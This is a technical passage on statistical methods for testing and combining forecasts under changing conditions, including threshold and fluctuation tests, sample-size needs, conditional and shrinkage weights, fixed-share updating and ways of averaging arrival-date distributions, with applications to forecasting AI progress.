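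The software command described in *Conditional evaluation of predictive models* (2024) runs the test on independent cross-sectional data as well as on time series, so in principle it could compare sources across many AI benchmarks at one date. But when one new model sets the records on several benchmarks, those results aren't independent. The test also assumes the benchmark source is superior unless there is enough evidence to reject that, so almost any source will pass when there are few outcomes. The smallest sample in the paper's simulations had 250 forecasts.

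### Searching for a threshold

If the mechanism doesn't suggest a threshold, the analyst may be tempted to try several and keep the one that separates the sources best. Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2021), in *Evaluating Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, make this search part of the test. Their simplest model is

ΔL = *μ* + *θ*·1(*S* ≥ *γ*) + error

*S* is the condition and *γ* is the unknown threshold. The term 1(*S* ≥ *γ*) equals 1 when the condition is at or above the threshold and 0 otherwise, so the average loss difference is *μ* below the threshold and *μ* + *θ* at or above it. The null hypothesis is that *μ* and *θ* are both zero.

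The analyst calculates a Wald statistic *W*(*γ*) for every threshold between, for example, the 15th and 85th percentiles of the condition. The test statistic is the largest of these values, or alternatively an average of them:

sup-*W* = largest *W*(*γ*) over all the thresholds tried

The ordinary chi-squared cut-off doesn't apply when the analyst searches for the threshold, because it is meant for a single threshold chosen in advance. If the sources are equally accurate, there is no true threshold, and the analyst just picks the split that happens to give the largest statistic. By a rough calculation, with many independent loss differences of equal variance, that statistic would exceed the usual 5.99 about a quarter of the time, and the correct 5% cut-off would be around 10. In the previous section's example with 20 questions per regime, *T* was 8.0, which is significant if the analyst fixed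 the threshold in advance but not if the analyst searched for it.

Odendahl and colleagues get the cut-off by simulation. They multiply each forecast's contribution to the statistic by a random number from a standard normal distribution, which removes any real difference between the sources. They then recalculate *W* at every threshold and record the largest value. They repeat this many times and use the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the cut-off. Because each repetition searches every threshold, the cut-off accounts for that search.

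Even with this cut-off, the test rejects too often in small samples. With 50 forecasts, a nominal 5% test based on the largest statistic rejected a true null hypothesis 13% to 14% of the time, and one based on the average statistic did so about 10% of the time. With 100 forecasts, the rates were 8% to 9% and about 7%. An analyst with few outcomes should use the average and shouldn't read much into a result that barely exceeds the cut-off. Extreme splits are also fragile in small samples because they leave few questions on one side. With 20 questions, a threshold at the 15th percentile leaves three.

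Searching for a threshold is worthwhile when one source is more accurate below it and the other above it, but their average losses are equal. In simulations of that case, an ordinary test of average loss had no power, while the threshold test's power grew with the size of the difference. When one source was better by the same amount throughout, the ordinary test was slightly more powerful.

In the paper's real example, which covers 1966 to 2011, the gap between long-term and short-term US interest rates did not help on average in forecasting how much more shares would return than safe assets. But when economic growth was low, forecasts that used the gap were significantly better than the historical mean.

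As with the pairwise test, a constant difference can also cause a rejection, so the analyst still needs to examine *θ* separately. Odendahl and colleagues recommend also calculating each source's own loss in each regime, because the loss difference alone doesn't show whether one source improved or the other got worse.

### Searching for a date of change

An analyst who has no condition in mind can check whether the ranking changed over time. The fluctuation test, which Giacomini and Rossi published in 2010, calculates a *t*-statistic for the average loss difference in a rolling window of *m* forecasts:

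*F*ₜ = (average ΔL in the window around *t*) / (its standard error)

The test statistic is the largest absolute value of *F*ₜ. Its critical value again has to allow for the search, this time over windows, and it depends on the share of the record each window covers. If that share is three tenths, the 5% critical value is about 3 instead of 1.96.

In Rossi's exchange-rate example, a model based on interest rates had a mean squared error of 0.0249 over the full record for the British pound against the dollar, compared with 0.0245 for a forecast of no change. The fluctuation test shows that the interest-rate model was significantly better in the mid-1980s but not afterwards, a change that can't be seen in the full-record averages.

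The fluctuation test works best when relative accuracy drifts gradually. When relative accuracy makes a single large switch, Rossi recommends the one-time reversal test. It splits the record at each possible date, tests whether the average loss difference is zero on both sides, and uses the largest of the resulting statistics. The procedure is the same as the threshold search, with the calendar date as the condition.

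Neither test suits a regime that comes and goes quickly. Suppose progress alternates between fast and slow every six months and the rolling window covers two years. Every window contains equal parts of both regimes, so a reversal in the forecasts' relative accuracy averages out. In Odendahl and colleagues' simulations, the condition changed at random from one forecast to the next, and the fluctuation test had no power for the same reason.

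A date of change has another drawback for AI forecasts. If a test showed that superforecasters overtook experts in 2025, the analyst still wouldn't know what would put experts ahead again.

### How many questions a test needs

Power is the chance that a test detects a difference that really exists. Suppose the average loss difference in one regime is *d* standard deviations. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, the number of independent questions needed is about

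*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84)/*d*)²

The 1.96 is the test's cut-off, and 0.84 is the extra distance that puts 80% of results beyond it. If *d* is one half, *n* is 31.4, so the analyst needs 32 questions in that regime. Testing whether two regimes differ takes twice as many questions per regime to detect a gap of the same size, because both averages are uncertain.

| Size of difference, in standard deviations | Questions needed to test one regime's average | Questions needed per regime to test a gap between two regimes |
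|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 126 | 252 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 63 |
| 1 | 8 | 16 |

(The formula uses the normal distribution. A *t*-test needs about two more questions in the middle column.)

Half a standard deviation is a sizeable difference. Under squared error, if the gap between two forecasts stays constant, *d* is the distance from their midpoint to the expected outcome, divided by the outcome's standard deviation. In the previous section's example, the panel's 8 hours and the trend's 32 had a midpoint of 16. If outcomes vary by one doubling, a *d* of one half means they centre on about 23 hours, clearly closer to the trend's forecast. Even so, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require 32 independent questions with a similar pattern.

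Questions tied to the same model release provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions. With five correlated questions per release, the analyst in the previous section's example would need three times as many questions, or 96 from about 20 releases in each regime.

The AI record falls far short of this. Even if the XPT's four comparisons on AI were independent, a *t*-test on them would detect a difference of half a standard deviation only about 11% of the time. There are no resolved comparisons for slow compute growth, and there are only the two forecasts of SWE-bench Verified, made at different dates, for benchmarks near their ceiling. A new survey that added six independent questions per regime each year would take more than five years to reach 32.

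### Trying several conditions

With so few outcomes, it is tempting to try one condition after another until something is significant. Suppose the analyst tests ten conditions that have no effect. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

Overlap between conditions, such as a benchmark's saturation and its age, usually reduces the chance of at least one false positive, but that chance still exceeds 5% unless the tests are effectively identical. Trying different thresholds, lead times or scoring rules also raises it, even if the final report includes only one version.

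The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten conditions, the threshold for each test is 0.5% instead of 5%. This keeps the overall chance of a false finding at or below 5%, but raises the number of questions needed from 32 to 54. An analyst would do better to name one or two conditions in advance and label everything else exploratory. Any exploratory finding needs to be tested on questions that resolve later.

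Small samples also exaggerate the effects that reach significance. With 12 independent questions, an average loss difference must be at least 0.57 standard deviations to pass an ordinary 5% test. If the true difference is 0.3 standard deviations, every significant result in the right direction will be nearly twice the true value or more. An analyst who based weights on such a result would shift them too far.

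### When the test cannot reject

For the foreseeable future, most tests of conditions on AI forecasts will fail to reject the null hypothesis, but this doesn't show that the sources are equally accurate. Suppose ten independent questions give an average loss difference (A minus B) of −0.2, with a standard deviation of 1. The 95% interval runs from −0.9 to +0.5, so the data are compatible with a large advantage for A, a moderate one for B, or none. A confidence set that contains every source is uninformative for the same reason.

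The analyst should report that interval for each regime, with the numbers of questions and independent groups behind it. They should also report how many conditions and thresholds they tried. It also helps to state the smallest difference the test had an 80% chance of detecting. With ten questions, that is about one standard deviation, so the test could reliably detect only a very large effect.

Showing that two sources are nearly equal requires a different test. The analyst decides what difference would be too small to matter, such as 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, then checks whether a 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within those limits. Even if the sources were exactly equal, the analyst would need about 215 independent questions for an 80% chance of passing the test. An analyst who keeps equal weights after an insignificant result is therefore doing so because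 equal weights have worked well in other fields and are easy to use, and has no evidence yet that AI forecasters are equally good.

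## Setting weights that change with the condition

Conditional weights improve the forecast only if the analyst can estimate them well enough, whatever the tests find. The methods below start with a choice between two sources and end with weights for regimes that nobody can observe. Most of the evidence comes from economics, and the AI examples use invented numbers.

### Picking the source with the lower predicted loss

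Giacomini and White's selection rule uses the same regression as their test:

1. Regress past loss differences (A minus B) on a constant and the condition.
2. Put today's value of the condition into the fitted equation.
3. Use A if the predicted difference is zero or negative, and B if it is positive.

Suppose the condition is a benchmark's best score as a share of the highest attainable score, and the regression gives

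predicted ΔL = 0.8 − 1.2 × share

At a share of 50% the prediction is +0.2, so the analyst uses B. At 80% it is −0.16, so the analyst uses A. The regression sets the threshold for switching at two thirds. For year-ahead forecasts, the regression can use only those made at least a year ago.

This rule ignores the size of the predicted difference, so a prediction of −0.01 moves all the weight to A, just as −1 would. Granziera and Sekhposyan (2018), in *Predicting relative forecasting performance*, propose an averaging rule that avoids such jumps. They replace the loss difference with a variable that equals 1 if B had the smaller loss and 0 otherwise, then regress that variable on the condition. The fitted value estimates the probability that B is more accurate, and they use it as B's weight.

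Whether averaging beats selection depends on how correlated the sources' errors are. In the first section's example, the better source in each regime has an expected squared error of 1 and the other has 3. If the errors are normal and uncorrelated, the better source is closer to the outcome two thirds of the time. Giving it two thirds of the weight produces an expected squared error of 0.78, compared with 1 for using it alone. With a correlation of 0.8, it is closer 74% of the time, but giving it 74% of the weight produces an expected squared error of 1.28, so using it alone is better.

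### Gains on US inflation and output

Granziera and Sekhposyan tested both rules on monthly US industrial production and inflation. They built 117 models, each adding one economic variable to an autoregression (a forecast of a series from its own past values). They paired each model with the plain autoregression and tried 27 conditions, including recession indicators, financial stress, uncertainty and the pair's own past performance. They fitted each rule to the latest ten years of loss differences.

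The table shows the largest reductions in root mean squared error from the averaging rule.

| Series | Lead time | Compared with the autoregression | Compared with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 1 month | 12% | 4% |
| Industrial production | 12 months | 16% | 11% |
| Inflation | 1 month | 3.5% | 7% |
| Inflation | 12 months | 8.5% | 10.5% |

The selection rule's largest gain over the autoregression was 21%, at 12 months. All these figures are best cases, each the largest of about 3,000 results from 117 models and 27 conditions, and an analyst working at the time wouldn't have known which combination to use. For industrial production, selection beat the autoregression for a little over half of the models on average. For inflation, it did so for only about 29 of the 117 models one month ahead and 40 at 12 months ahead.

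The test was also only partly realistic. At each date the rules used only earlier observations, but they used revised figures, which forecasters might not have had at the time. Some conditions, such as official US recession dates, also become known only after a delay.

Still, the conditions appear to have contained useful information. The added economic variables helped most in turbulent periods, while the plain autoregression was usually good enough in calm ones. The averaging rule seldom did better when Granziera and Sekhposyan removed the condition and relied only on how often each model had won.

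They also tried switching away from the autoregression only when the regression coefficient was statistically significant. This did slightly worse because it rarely switched. An analyst therefore doesn't have to wait for statistical significance before changing weights, at least with 120 monthly loss differences to learn from. With only ten outcomes, the estimated coefficient would be much noisier.

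### When switching pays

In *Conditional Rotation Between Forecasting Models*, Zhu and Timmermann (2021) worked out when switching between two models beats always using the same one. Neither model can be too dominant, because the predicted difference between their losses has to change sign as the condition changes. At least one model must contain a reasonably strong signal about the outcome. The condition must also be correlated with the product of the forecast error and the information that only one model uses.

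The condition has to help predict whether the outcome will fall above or below the midpoint between the two forecasts, because that determines which forecast is closer.

A condition can help set the weights without predicting whether outcomes will be high or low. For example, it might show when the more extreme of two forecasts tends to be right, if the extreme forecast is sometimes the higher one and sometimes the lower. There is less room for this with AI forecasts because trend extrapolations usually predict faster progress than expert panels do. A useful condition would have to predict whether progress will be faster or slower than the midpoint of the two forecasts, and an analyst could also use that prediction to adjust the forecast directly.

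Zhu and Timmermann simulated switching with 100 past loss differences to learn from. The table covers the case where one model's predictor explains about 7% of the variation in the outcome and the other model always forecasts zero. The first column shows the correlation in their third requirement.

| Correlation | Squared error of switching, relative to equal weights |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 0.38 | 0.94 |
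| 0.19 | 0.98 |
| 0.06 | 1.00 |

With a weak correlation of 0.19, switching based on a hundred past comparisons reduced the loss by only 2%. Switching was somewhat less accurate with half as many comparisons and somewhat more accurate with twice as many. Switching on a nearly useless condition raised the loss by no more than about 2% compared with always using the model that had the predictor.

Zhu and Timmermann's study of inflation forecasts is closer to the AI case because it uses published forecasts from people and institutions. They used ten years of past quarterly losses to decide when to switch between the Federal Reserve's forecasts and the average of the Survey of Professional Forecasters. When they used the unemployment gap (a measure of slack in the labour market) as the condition and scored the forecasts on fully revised inflation data, switching reduced squared error by 10% to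 30% compared with either source.

Measured against the figures available two quarters after the forecast period, switching was still 17% to 23% better than the survey but only about as good as the Federal Reserve's forecasts. So most of the gain over the better source depended on which version of the outcome was used. The Federal Reserve also waits about five years to publish these forecasts, so outsiders couldn't have applied the rule at the time.

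Switching did worse for US share returns, where both the predictors and the conditions were weak. Switching based on the unemployment gap beat a simple historical average for only 3 of 17 predictors. An equal-weighted average of all 17 forecasts had 2.3% lower squared error than the historical average, and switching between those two was about as accurate as using the equal-weighted average alone.

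These results are for models that forecasters re-estimate regularly, and the theory behind them assumes long records. Timmermann and Zhu (2022), in *Gains from Switching Between Forecasts*, also analyse predictors that change very slowly, which are common in economic data.

### How accurately the analyst must identify the regime

Suppose the analyst in the two-regime example identifies the regime correctly with probability *q* and uses the source that is better in it. The expected loss is

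*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 3 = 3 − 2*q*

Equal weights don't require the analyst to identify anything. If both sources are unbiased and their errors have correlation *r*, the expected loss is the same in both regimes:

(1 + 3 + 2*r*√3)/4

With uncorrelated errors this is 1.0, so equal weights are as good as perfect switching. With a correlation of 0.8 it is 1.69, and switching is better only if *q* exceeds about 0.65.

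An analyst who is unsure of the regime can do better by shifting only part of the weight. The best weight on the source that looks better is

½ + (2*q* − 1)/(4 − 2*r*√3)

The table caps this weight at 1, so that the other source never gets a negative weight.

| Chance of identifying the regime | Loss from switching | Loss from partial weights, uncorrelated errors | Loss from partial weights, correlation 0.8 |
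|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.69 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 0.99 | 1.66 |
| 70% | 1.6 | 0.96 | 1.56 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 0.91 | 1.40 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 0.84 | 1.20 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

When the two regimes are equally likely, the partial weights are equal. If the forecasts' errors are uncorrelated, partial weights beat switching even when the regime is certain, because averaging cancels some of the error. At a correlation of 0.8, averaging cancels little, so the analyst may as well switch completely once one regime is at least about 80% likely. The partial weights are optimal only if the analyst knows the regime probability *q*, the error correlation and the losses in each regime, all of which have to be estimated.

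Long lead times make it harder to reach the required *q*. Suppose each regime has a 5% chance of giving way to the other every month, and relative accuracy depends on the regime at the date being forecast. An analyst who is certain of today's regime then has a probability of

½(1 + 0.9¹²) = 64%

of being right about the regime in a year's time, which is just short of the 65% that switching needs at a correlation of 0.8. Six months ahead the probability is 77%, and switching has a loss of 1.47 compared with 1.69 for equal weights. Two years ahead it is 54%, which is little better than guessing.

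### Shrinking regime weights towards the pooled weight

A more cautious approach estimates a weight within each regime but trusts it only as far as the data allow. The analyst also estimates a pooled weight from all the regimes together, and then shrinks each regime's weight towards it. With *n* past outcomes in the regime, the weight is

*w* = *n*/(*n* + *k*) × regime estimate + *k*/(*n* + *k*) × pooled weight

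The constant *k* is the number of outcomes at which the regime's own estimate and the pooled estimate count equally. Suppose a regime has 6 outcomes, its own estimate of source A's weight is 0.9, the pooled estimate is 0.5, and *k* is 12. The regime's estimate counts for 6/(6 + 12), or one third, so A's weight is 0.63. With 24 outcomes and the same estimates, A's weight would be 0.77.

The right *k* depends on how noisy the estimates are compared with how much the true weights vary between regimes. If an estimate from *n* outcomes has error variance of about *σ*²/*n*, and the true regime weights vary around the pooled weight with variance *τ*², the best *k* is *σ*²/*τ*².

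In the worked example for fixed weights, where the two sources' errors had standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.8, *σ*² is about 1.9. If the true weights typically differ from the pooled weight by 0.4, *τ*² is 0.16 and *k* is about 12. If they typically differ by only 0.2, *k* rises to about 48, and the weight in the example drops from 0.63 to 0.54. An analyst with few regimes can't estimate *τ*² well, so they should choose a large *k*.

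For AI forecasts, *n* should again count independent groups of questions, such as those decided by different model releases. The formula gives the pooled weight to any regime with no past outcomes, which currently includes slow compute growth. If there are too few outcomes to estimate even the pooled weight, the analyst can use equal weights in its place.

A minimum count is a cruder way to protect against noisy estimates. Karthikeyan and colleagues set a 13-week minimum for their housing forecasts, and a regime with less data gets the pooled weights. The weights therefore switch from pooled to fully regime-specific at 13 weeks, whereas shrinkage moves them gradually. An analyst can also combine the two methods, for example by requiring at least three independent groups before starting to move away from the pooled weight.

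The choice of fallback weights below the minimum also matters. An earlier version of the housing system gave its five forecasting methods equal weight whenever a regime had no past data, instead of using the pooled weights. This coding error affected 780 test forecasts and accounted for about a fifth of the apparent benefit of regime weights at 13 weeks. It also made regime weights appear to have fixed poor forecasts during periods of falling interest rates. Those forecasts used no information about the regime, so any improvement came from the equal weights. An analyst can catch this kind of mistake by separately scoring the questions on which the rule fell back to a default.

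The formula that turns past accuracy into weights can also make the weights too sensitive to small differences in accuracy. Karthikeyan and colleagues define a method's skill as its percentage improvement on a forecast of no change, take the median skill *s* over past forecasts, and make each weight proportional to e^(*s*/0.05). Two methods with skills of 25% and 20% would then get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, even though a few outcomes could reverse their ranking. They chose the 0.05 by hand. They also tried setting it from past data and shrinking the weights towards equal ones, but this didn't improve the forecasts enough for them to adopt it.

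### Smooth and feature-based weights

When a condition varies continuously, sharp regimes waste information. A benchmark at 79% of its ceiling is much more like one at 81% than one at 20%, yet a threshold of 80% would group it with the latter. A logistic curve lets the weight change gradually with the condition *z*:

weight on A = 1/(1 + e^(−(*a* + *bz*)))

With *a* = −4 and *b* = 6, for example, A's weight is 0.27 when the best score is 50% of the attainable maximum, 0.69 at 80% and 0.80 at 90%. The analyst estimates *a* and *b* by minimizing the combined forecast's loss on past questions, and can shrink *b* towards zero when data are scarce. This takes no more parameters than setting separate weights for two regimes. However, the past questions must cover a wide range of the condition, or the curve will extrapolate to values where nobody has compared the sources.

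Feature-based weights extend this to many conditions at once, as the second-best method in the M4 competition did. A version for AI forecasts might use a benchmark's age, how far its scores are from the ceiling, the lead time and the recent rate of progress. With five sources, four features and a constant, even a simple version has 20 parameters and would need hundreds of resolved questions on many unrelated benchmarks. Granziera and Sekhposyan suggest the simpler approach of combining several conditions into one index, which in their tests often worked at least as well as any single condition.

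Another approach derives the weight from the predicted loss difference. Under squared error, the best weight for two sources given the condition is

weight on A = ½ − E[ΔL]/(2*D*)

Here E[ΔL] is the predicted loss difference (A minus B), and *D* is the expected squared gap between the two forecasts. The analyst can calculate the gap without waiting for an outcome, so they need past results only to predict the loss difference.

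Suppose a panel (source A) forecasts a time horizon of 8 hours and a trend extrapolation (source B) forecasts 32. The gap is two doublings, so *D* is 4. If the condition predicts that the panel's loss will be larger by 2, the panel's weight is ½ − 2/8 = ¼, and the combined forecast is about 23 hours. Selection would have given 32 hours. The formula becomes unstable when the forecasts are close together. With a gap of half a doubling, *D* is 0.25, and a predicted loss difference of 0.3 gives the panel a negative weight. The weight matters less here because the forecasts nearly agree, but the analyst should still keep it between 0 and 1.

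*Conditionally Optimal Weights and Forward-Looking Approaches to Combining Forecasts* (Gibbs and Vasnev, 2024) develops weights of this general kind. Granziera and Sekhposyan, describing an earlier version, report that the weights depend on how well each model is expected to perform given its past performance, and that they improved inflation forecasts considerably. The theory covers only squared error. The method needs a long, regular series of losses in which good performance tends to persist, and AI forecasters don't have one yet.

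### Regimes that nobody labels

In 2005, the economists Elliott and Timmermann proposed combination weights for conditions, or regimes, that the analyst cannot observe and must infer from the data. Their method assumes that the hidden regime follows a Markov process, in which the chance of moving to another regime depends only on the current one. The analyst estimates a set of weights for each regime and the probabilities of moving between regimes, then updates the probability of being in each regime as outcomes arrive. To make a forecast, the analyst combines the rival forecasts using each regime's weights, then averages the results, weighting each by its regime's probability at the date being forecast.

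Suppose the best weight on source A is 0.75 in regime 1 and 0.25 in regime 2. The analyst is 90% sure that regime 1 holds today, and each month the current regime has a 5% chance of switching to the other. The chance that regime 1 holds in a year is 61%, so A's weight is 0.61 × 0.75 + 0.39 × 0.25 = 0.56. This is close to equal weights, even though the analyst is confident about today's regime.

Elliott and Timmermann reported good results when they combined surveys and statistical models for several US economic series. But with two sources and two regimes, even a basic version of the method has about eight parameters: a weight, a constant and an error variance for each regime, plus two probabilities of switching. The record also has to contain several switches, or the analyst can't tell how long regimes last. Decades of quarterly data might meet these requirements, but the AI record doesn't.

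Sequential updating makes fewer assumptions. It starts with equal weights and adjusts them after every outcome, without modelling the regimes. The fixed-share rule, which the computer scientists Herbster and Warmuth published in 1998, was designed for cases where the best source changes from time to time. In a common version with *N* sources, each update has two steps:

*v*ᵢ = *w*ᵢe^(−*ηL*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *w*ⱼe^(−*ηL*ⱼ)

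new *w*ᵢ = (1 − *α*)*v*ᵢ + *α*/*N*

The first step reduces the weight of sources with a larger loss *L*, and *η* controls how quickly. The second step takes a share *α* of every source's weight and divides the total equally among all *N* sources. No source's weight can then fall below *α*/*N*, so a source that has done badly for years can recover.

Suppose A has a loss of 1 and B a loss of 3 on 20 questions in a row, and then the losses swap. With *η* = 0.5 and no sharing, B's weight falls to about two billionths, and B needs 20 wins to get back to one half. With *α* = 0.1, B's weight never falls below about 8%, and it reaches 66% after three wins. The drawback is that the rule always leaves some weight on the worse source.

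With the logarithmic score, *η* = 1 and the best choice of *α*, the rule also limits how far its total loss can exceed that of an analyst who always knew which source to use. This limit holds however outcomes arise. For two sources, 20 questions and one change in which source is better, it is 4.6, or 0.23 per question. That is large compared with most differences between sources, but the limit per question shrinks as the number of questions grows.

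Fixed share needs few settings and no labels, but it needs frequent outcomes. If forecasts look a year ahead, the weights respond to a change in the ranking at least a year late. When one model release resolves ten questions, updating the weights ten times would move them much too far, so the analyst should average the losses within each release and update once.

A related method, which Freund, Schapire and others published in 1997, handles sources that abstain. A source that doesn't forecast a question keeps its weight, and the method redistributes weight only among the sources that did forecast. Suppose three sources have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the third abstains. The combined forecast rescales the other two weights to 0.625 and 0.375 so that they sum to 1. After the outcome, the method redivides their original total of 0.8 between them, and the third source keeps its 0.2.

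This suits AI forecasting because many sources cover only part of the field. A benchmark extrapolation could abstain once scores are close to the ceiling, and a panel could abstain on a milestone it has never considered. The analyst can also enter one source twice, with one copy forecasting only when compute growth is fast and the other only when it is slow. Each copy then builds its own record, so the sequential method can weight the source differently under each observable condition. But the copy for slow growth would keep its starting weight until a slowdown produced outcomes. The analyst should also fix in advance when a source abstains, since otherwise forecasters could skip the questions they expect to get wrong.

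### Checking the weights on later questions

All these methods have settings, such as *k*, *η*, *α*, a threshold or the length of the past record. Any of them will look better than it is if the analyst chooses the settings and measures the gain on the same questions. Suppose the analyst tries 20 useless settings on 12 independent groups of questions, and each setting's difference in loss from equal weights has a standard deviation of 0.3 across groups. If the settings' results were independent, the best of them would appear to reduce the loss by about 0.16 on average, by luck. Similar settings give similar results, which would usually reduce the exaggeration but not eliminate it.

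The remedy is to split the questions by date:

1. Choose the method and its settings using only questions that resolved before a cut-off date.
2. Write down the settings, the scoring rule and the comparison to be made.
3. Apply the method to forecasts made after the cut-off, updating the weights only as outcomes arrive.
4. Compare its losses with those of equal weights on the same questions, grouped by model release.

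Weights that differ between regimes should beat equal weights, which are the main comparison, as well as a single fixed weight and weights that depend only on lead time. In the housing study, weights based only on lead time matched the average error of regime weights at 8 weeks (4.47%) and had a lower error at 13 weeks (6.83% compared with 6.99%). Without that comparison, readers would have attributed an effect of lead time to the regimes.

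For their final check, Karthikeyan and colleagues also fixed four hypotheses and the statistical tests before downloading the data, which covered up to 29 weekly forecast dates. The combined forecast had at least 60% less error than a no-change forecast at every lead time. But it was no more accurate than their best single model at 8 weeks, and slightly less accurate at 4. Comparing it only with the no-change forecast would have greatly overstated its value.

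For AI forecasts, the final check will have little statistical power for years. If conditional weights reduced the loss by 0.2 standard deviations, the analyst would need about 196 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Until enough questions have resolved, the analyst can publish both combinations for every question and keep equal weights as the main forecast. This takes almost no extra work and builds the record needed for a later comparison.

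Some signs of overfitting show up sooner:

- The gain is large on the questions used to choose the settings and mostly disappears on later ones.
- One period or one model release produces most of the gain. In the housing study, a single test period accounted for 60% to 75% of the apparent benefit of regime weights at 13 weeks.
- Weights based on randomly shuffled regime labels do about as well as those based on the real ones.
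- A small change in the threshold, *k* or the length of the record reverses the result.
- One new outcome moves a weight by 0.2 or more, or the estimates keep hitting the limits of 0 and 1.
- The method does well mainly on questions where it fell back to equal or pooled weights.

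## Combining arrival dates when future conditions are unknown

An analyst can combine single-number forecasts, such as those of a time horizon, by taking a weighted average. Arrival dates are harder to combine because each source gives a curve showing the probability of arrival by each year, and statisticians disagree about how to average curves. When the date is years away, the analyst also doesn't know which regime's weights to use.

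### Three ways to average curves

Suppose one source gives a 5% chance that AI will reach some milestone by a certain date and another gives 60%. (The numbers in this section are invented unless a source is named.) *F*ᵢ(*t*) is source *i*'s probability of arrival by date *t*, and *w*ᵢ is the weight given to that source.

Averaging probabilities, also known as the linear pool, uses

*F*(*t*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*F*ᵢ(*t*)

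With equal weights, 5% and 60% give 32.5%.

Averaging log odds converts each probability *p* into the logarithm of its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and averages those:

ln(*F*/(1 − *F*)) = Σ *w*ᵢ ln(*F*ᵢ/(1 − *F*ᵢ))

Probabilities of 5% and 60% correspond to odds of 1/19 and 3/2. With equal weights, the combined odds are the square root of their product, 0.28, or a probability of about 22%. This is lower than the simple average of 32.5% because 5% is much further from even odds than 60% is.

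Averaging quantiles means averaging dates instead of probabilities:

*F*⁻¹(*p*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*F*ᵢ⁻¹(*p*)

The analyst takes the date by which each source gives a 10% chance of arrival, averages those dates, and does the same for every other percentage. This requires each source's full curve of probability by date, so the 5% and 60% estimates alone are not enough.

The table compares the methods on two logistic curves. Source A has a median of 2034 and a scale of 2 years, and source B has a median of 2050 and a scale of 6 years. A larger scale means a wider curve. The log odds of arrival by *t* are (*t* − median)/scale. Averaging the log odds gives (*t* − 2038)/3, which is a logistic curve with a median of 2038. Averaging quantiles averages the medians and the scales.

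| | Chance by 2035 | Median | Middle 80% | Width in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 62% | 2034 | 2030–2038 | 9 |
| Source B | 8% | 2050 | 2037–2063 | 26 |
| Averaging probabilities | 35% | 2038 | 2031–2058 | 28 |
| Averaging log odds | 27% | 2038 | 2031–2045 | 13 |
| Averaging quantiles | 15% | 2042 | 2033–2051 | 18 |

Averaging probabilities gives the widest result because it keeps the disagreement between the sources. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023), a paper on combining epidemic models, gives the combined variance as the average of the sources' variances plus the variance of their mean dates. In the example these two terms are about 66 and 64, so roughly half of the combined variance comes from the disagreement. Averaging quantiles gives the same mean date, with a variance that is never larger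 than that from averaging probabilities.

Averaging log odds gives more weight to the more confident source, so the combined curve is closer to A's. With two equally weighted sources, averaging log odds always gives the same median as averaging probabilities, so the choice of method mainly affects the spread.

Averaging quantiles doesn't always work for AI dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives AGI only an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, so its 90% date is unknown and may be "never", which the analyst can't average with 2058. The other two methods still work because they need only the probability of arrival by each date.

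### Calibration

A source is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen, so its 80% intervals contain the outcome 80% of the time. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proved in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that averaging the probabilities of calibrated sources that differ gives a forecast that is too wide.

The proof uses the probability each source gave to the milestone arriving by the date it actually arrived. Over many milestones, a calibrated source's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. The pooled forecast's value is the average of the sources' values. Unless the sources' values are perfectly correlated, this average varies less than they do, so outcomes land near the middle of the pooled forecast too often. In the extreme case of two calibrated sources with independent values, the pooled 80% intervals would contain the outcome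 96% of the time.

The same widening helps when the sources are overconfident, and Gneiting and Ranjan give this as a reason the method succeeds in practice. They also discuss a correction that averages the probabilities and then reshapes the result with a fitted curve. Fitting that curve requires a record of outcomes, which doesn't exist for AI arrival dates.

Averaging quantiles has the opposite weakness. If every source is overconfident, the average is likely to be overconfident too, because disagreement between the sources does not widen the combined curve.

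The evidence conflicts on whether to average forecasters' probabilities or their quantiles. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* tested both methods on US professional forecasts of output growth and inflation. Averaging quantiles did better, whether the averaged probabilities were overconfident or underconfident. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, found the reverse across 49 studies of expert judgement. Averaged quantiles failed a calibration test at the 5% level in 28 of the studies, while equally weighted averages of probabilities failed in only 2.

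Economic forecasters get frequent feedback on a familiar quantity, while studies of expert judgement often concern things that nobody has measured well. AI arrival dates seem closer to the second group, which favours averaging probabilities, but this is an argument by analogy. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) treats the choice of method as an empirical question for each application and proposes a compromise between the two methods. An analyst would need past outcomes to decide how close that compromise should be to either method.

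### Probabilities or log odds

The case for averaging log odds is mostly empirical. In 2014, Satopää and colleagues found that it beat averaging probabilities on 69 geopolitical questions with about 1,300 forecasters. But averaging log odds usually gives more extreme answers, so it may have done better because those forecasters were underconfident. It wouldn't have the same advantage with overconfident sources.

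A reader's comment on *Average probabilities, not log odds* also gives a theoretical argument for averaging log odds. Suppose several experts follow the same stream of news, but each stops at a different, unknown time. Those who stopped later know more and tend to give more extreme probabilities, so an average should give more weight to extreme forecasts. In the reader's simulation, averaging log odds did better than averaging probabilities.

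The post itself argues the opposite. If one source's model is roughly right and the analyst doesn't know which, averaging the probabilities is correct, with each weighted by the chance that its model is right. Averaging log odds also gives a single extreme source great influence. If the 5% forecast had been 0.01%, averaging its log odds with those of the 60% forecast would give about 1% instead of 22%, while averaging the probabilities would give 30% instead of 32.5%.

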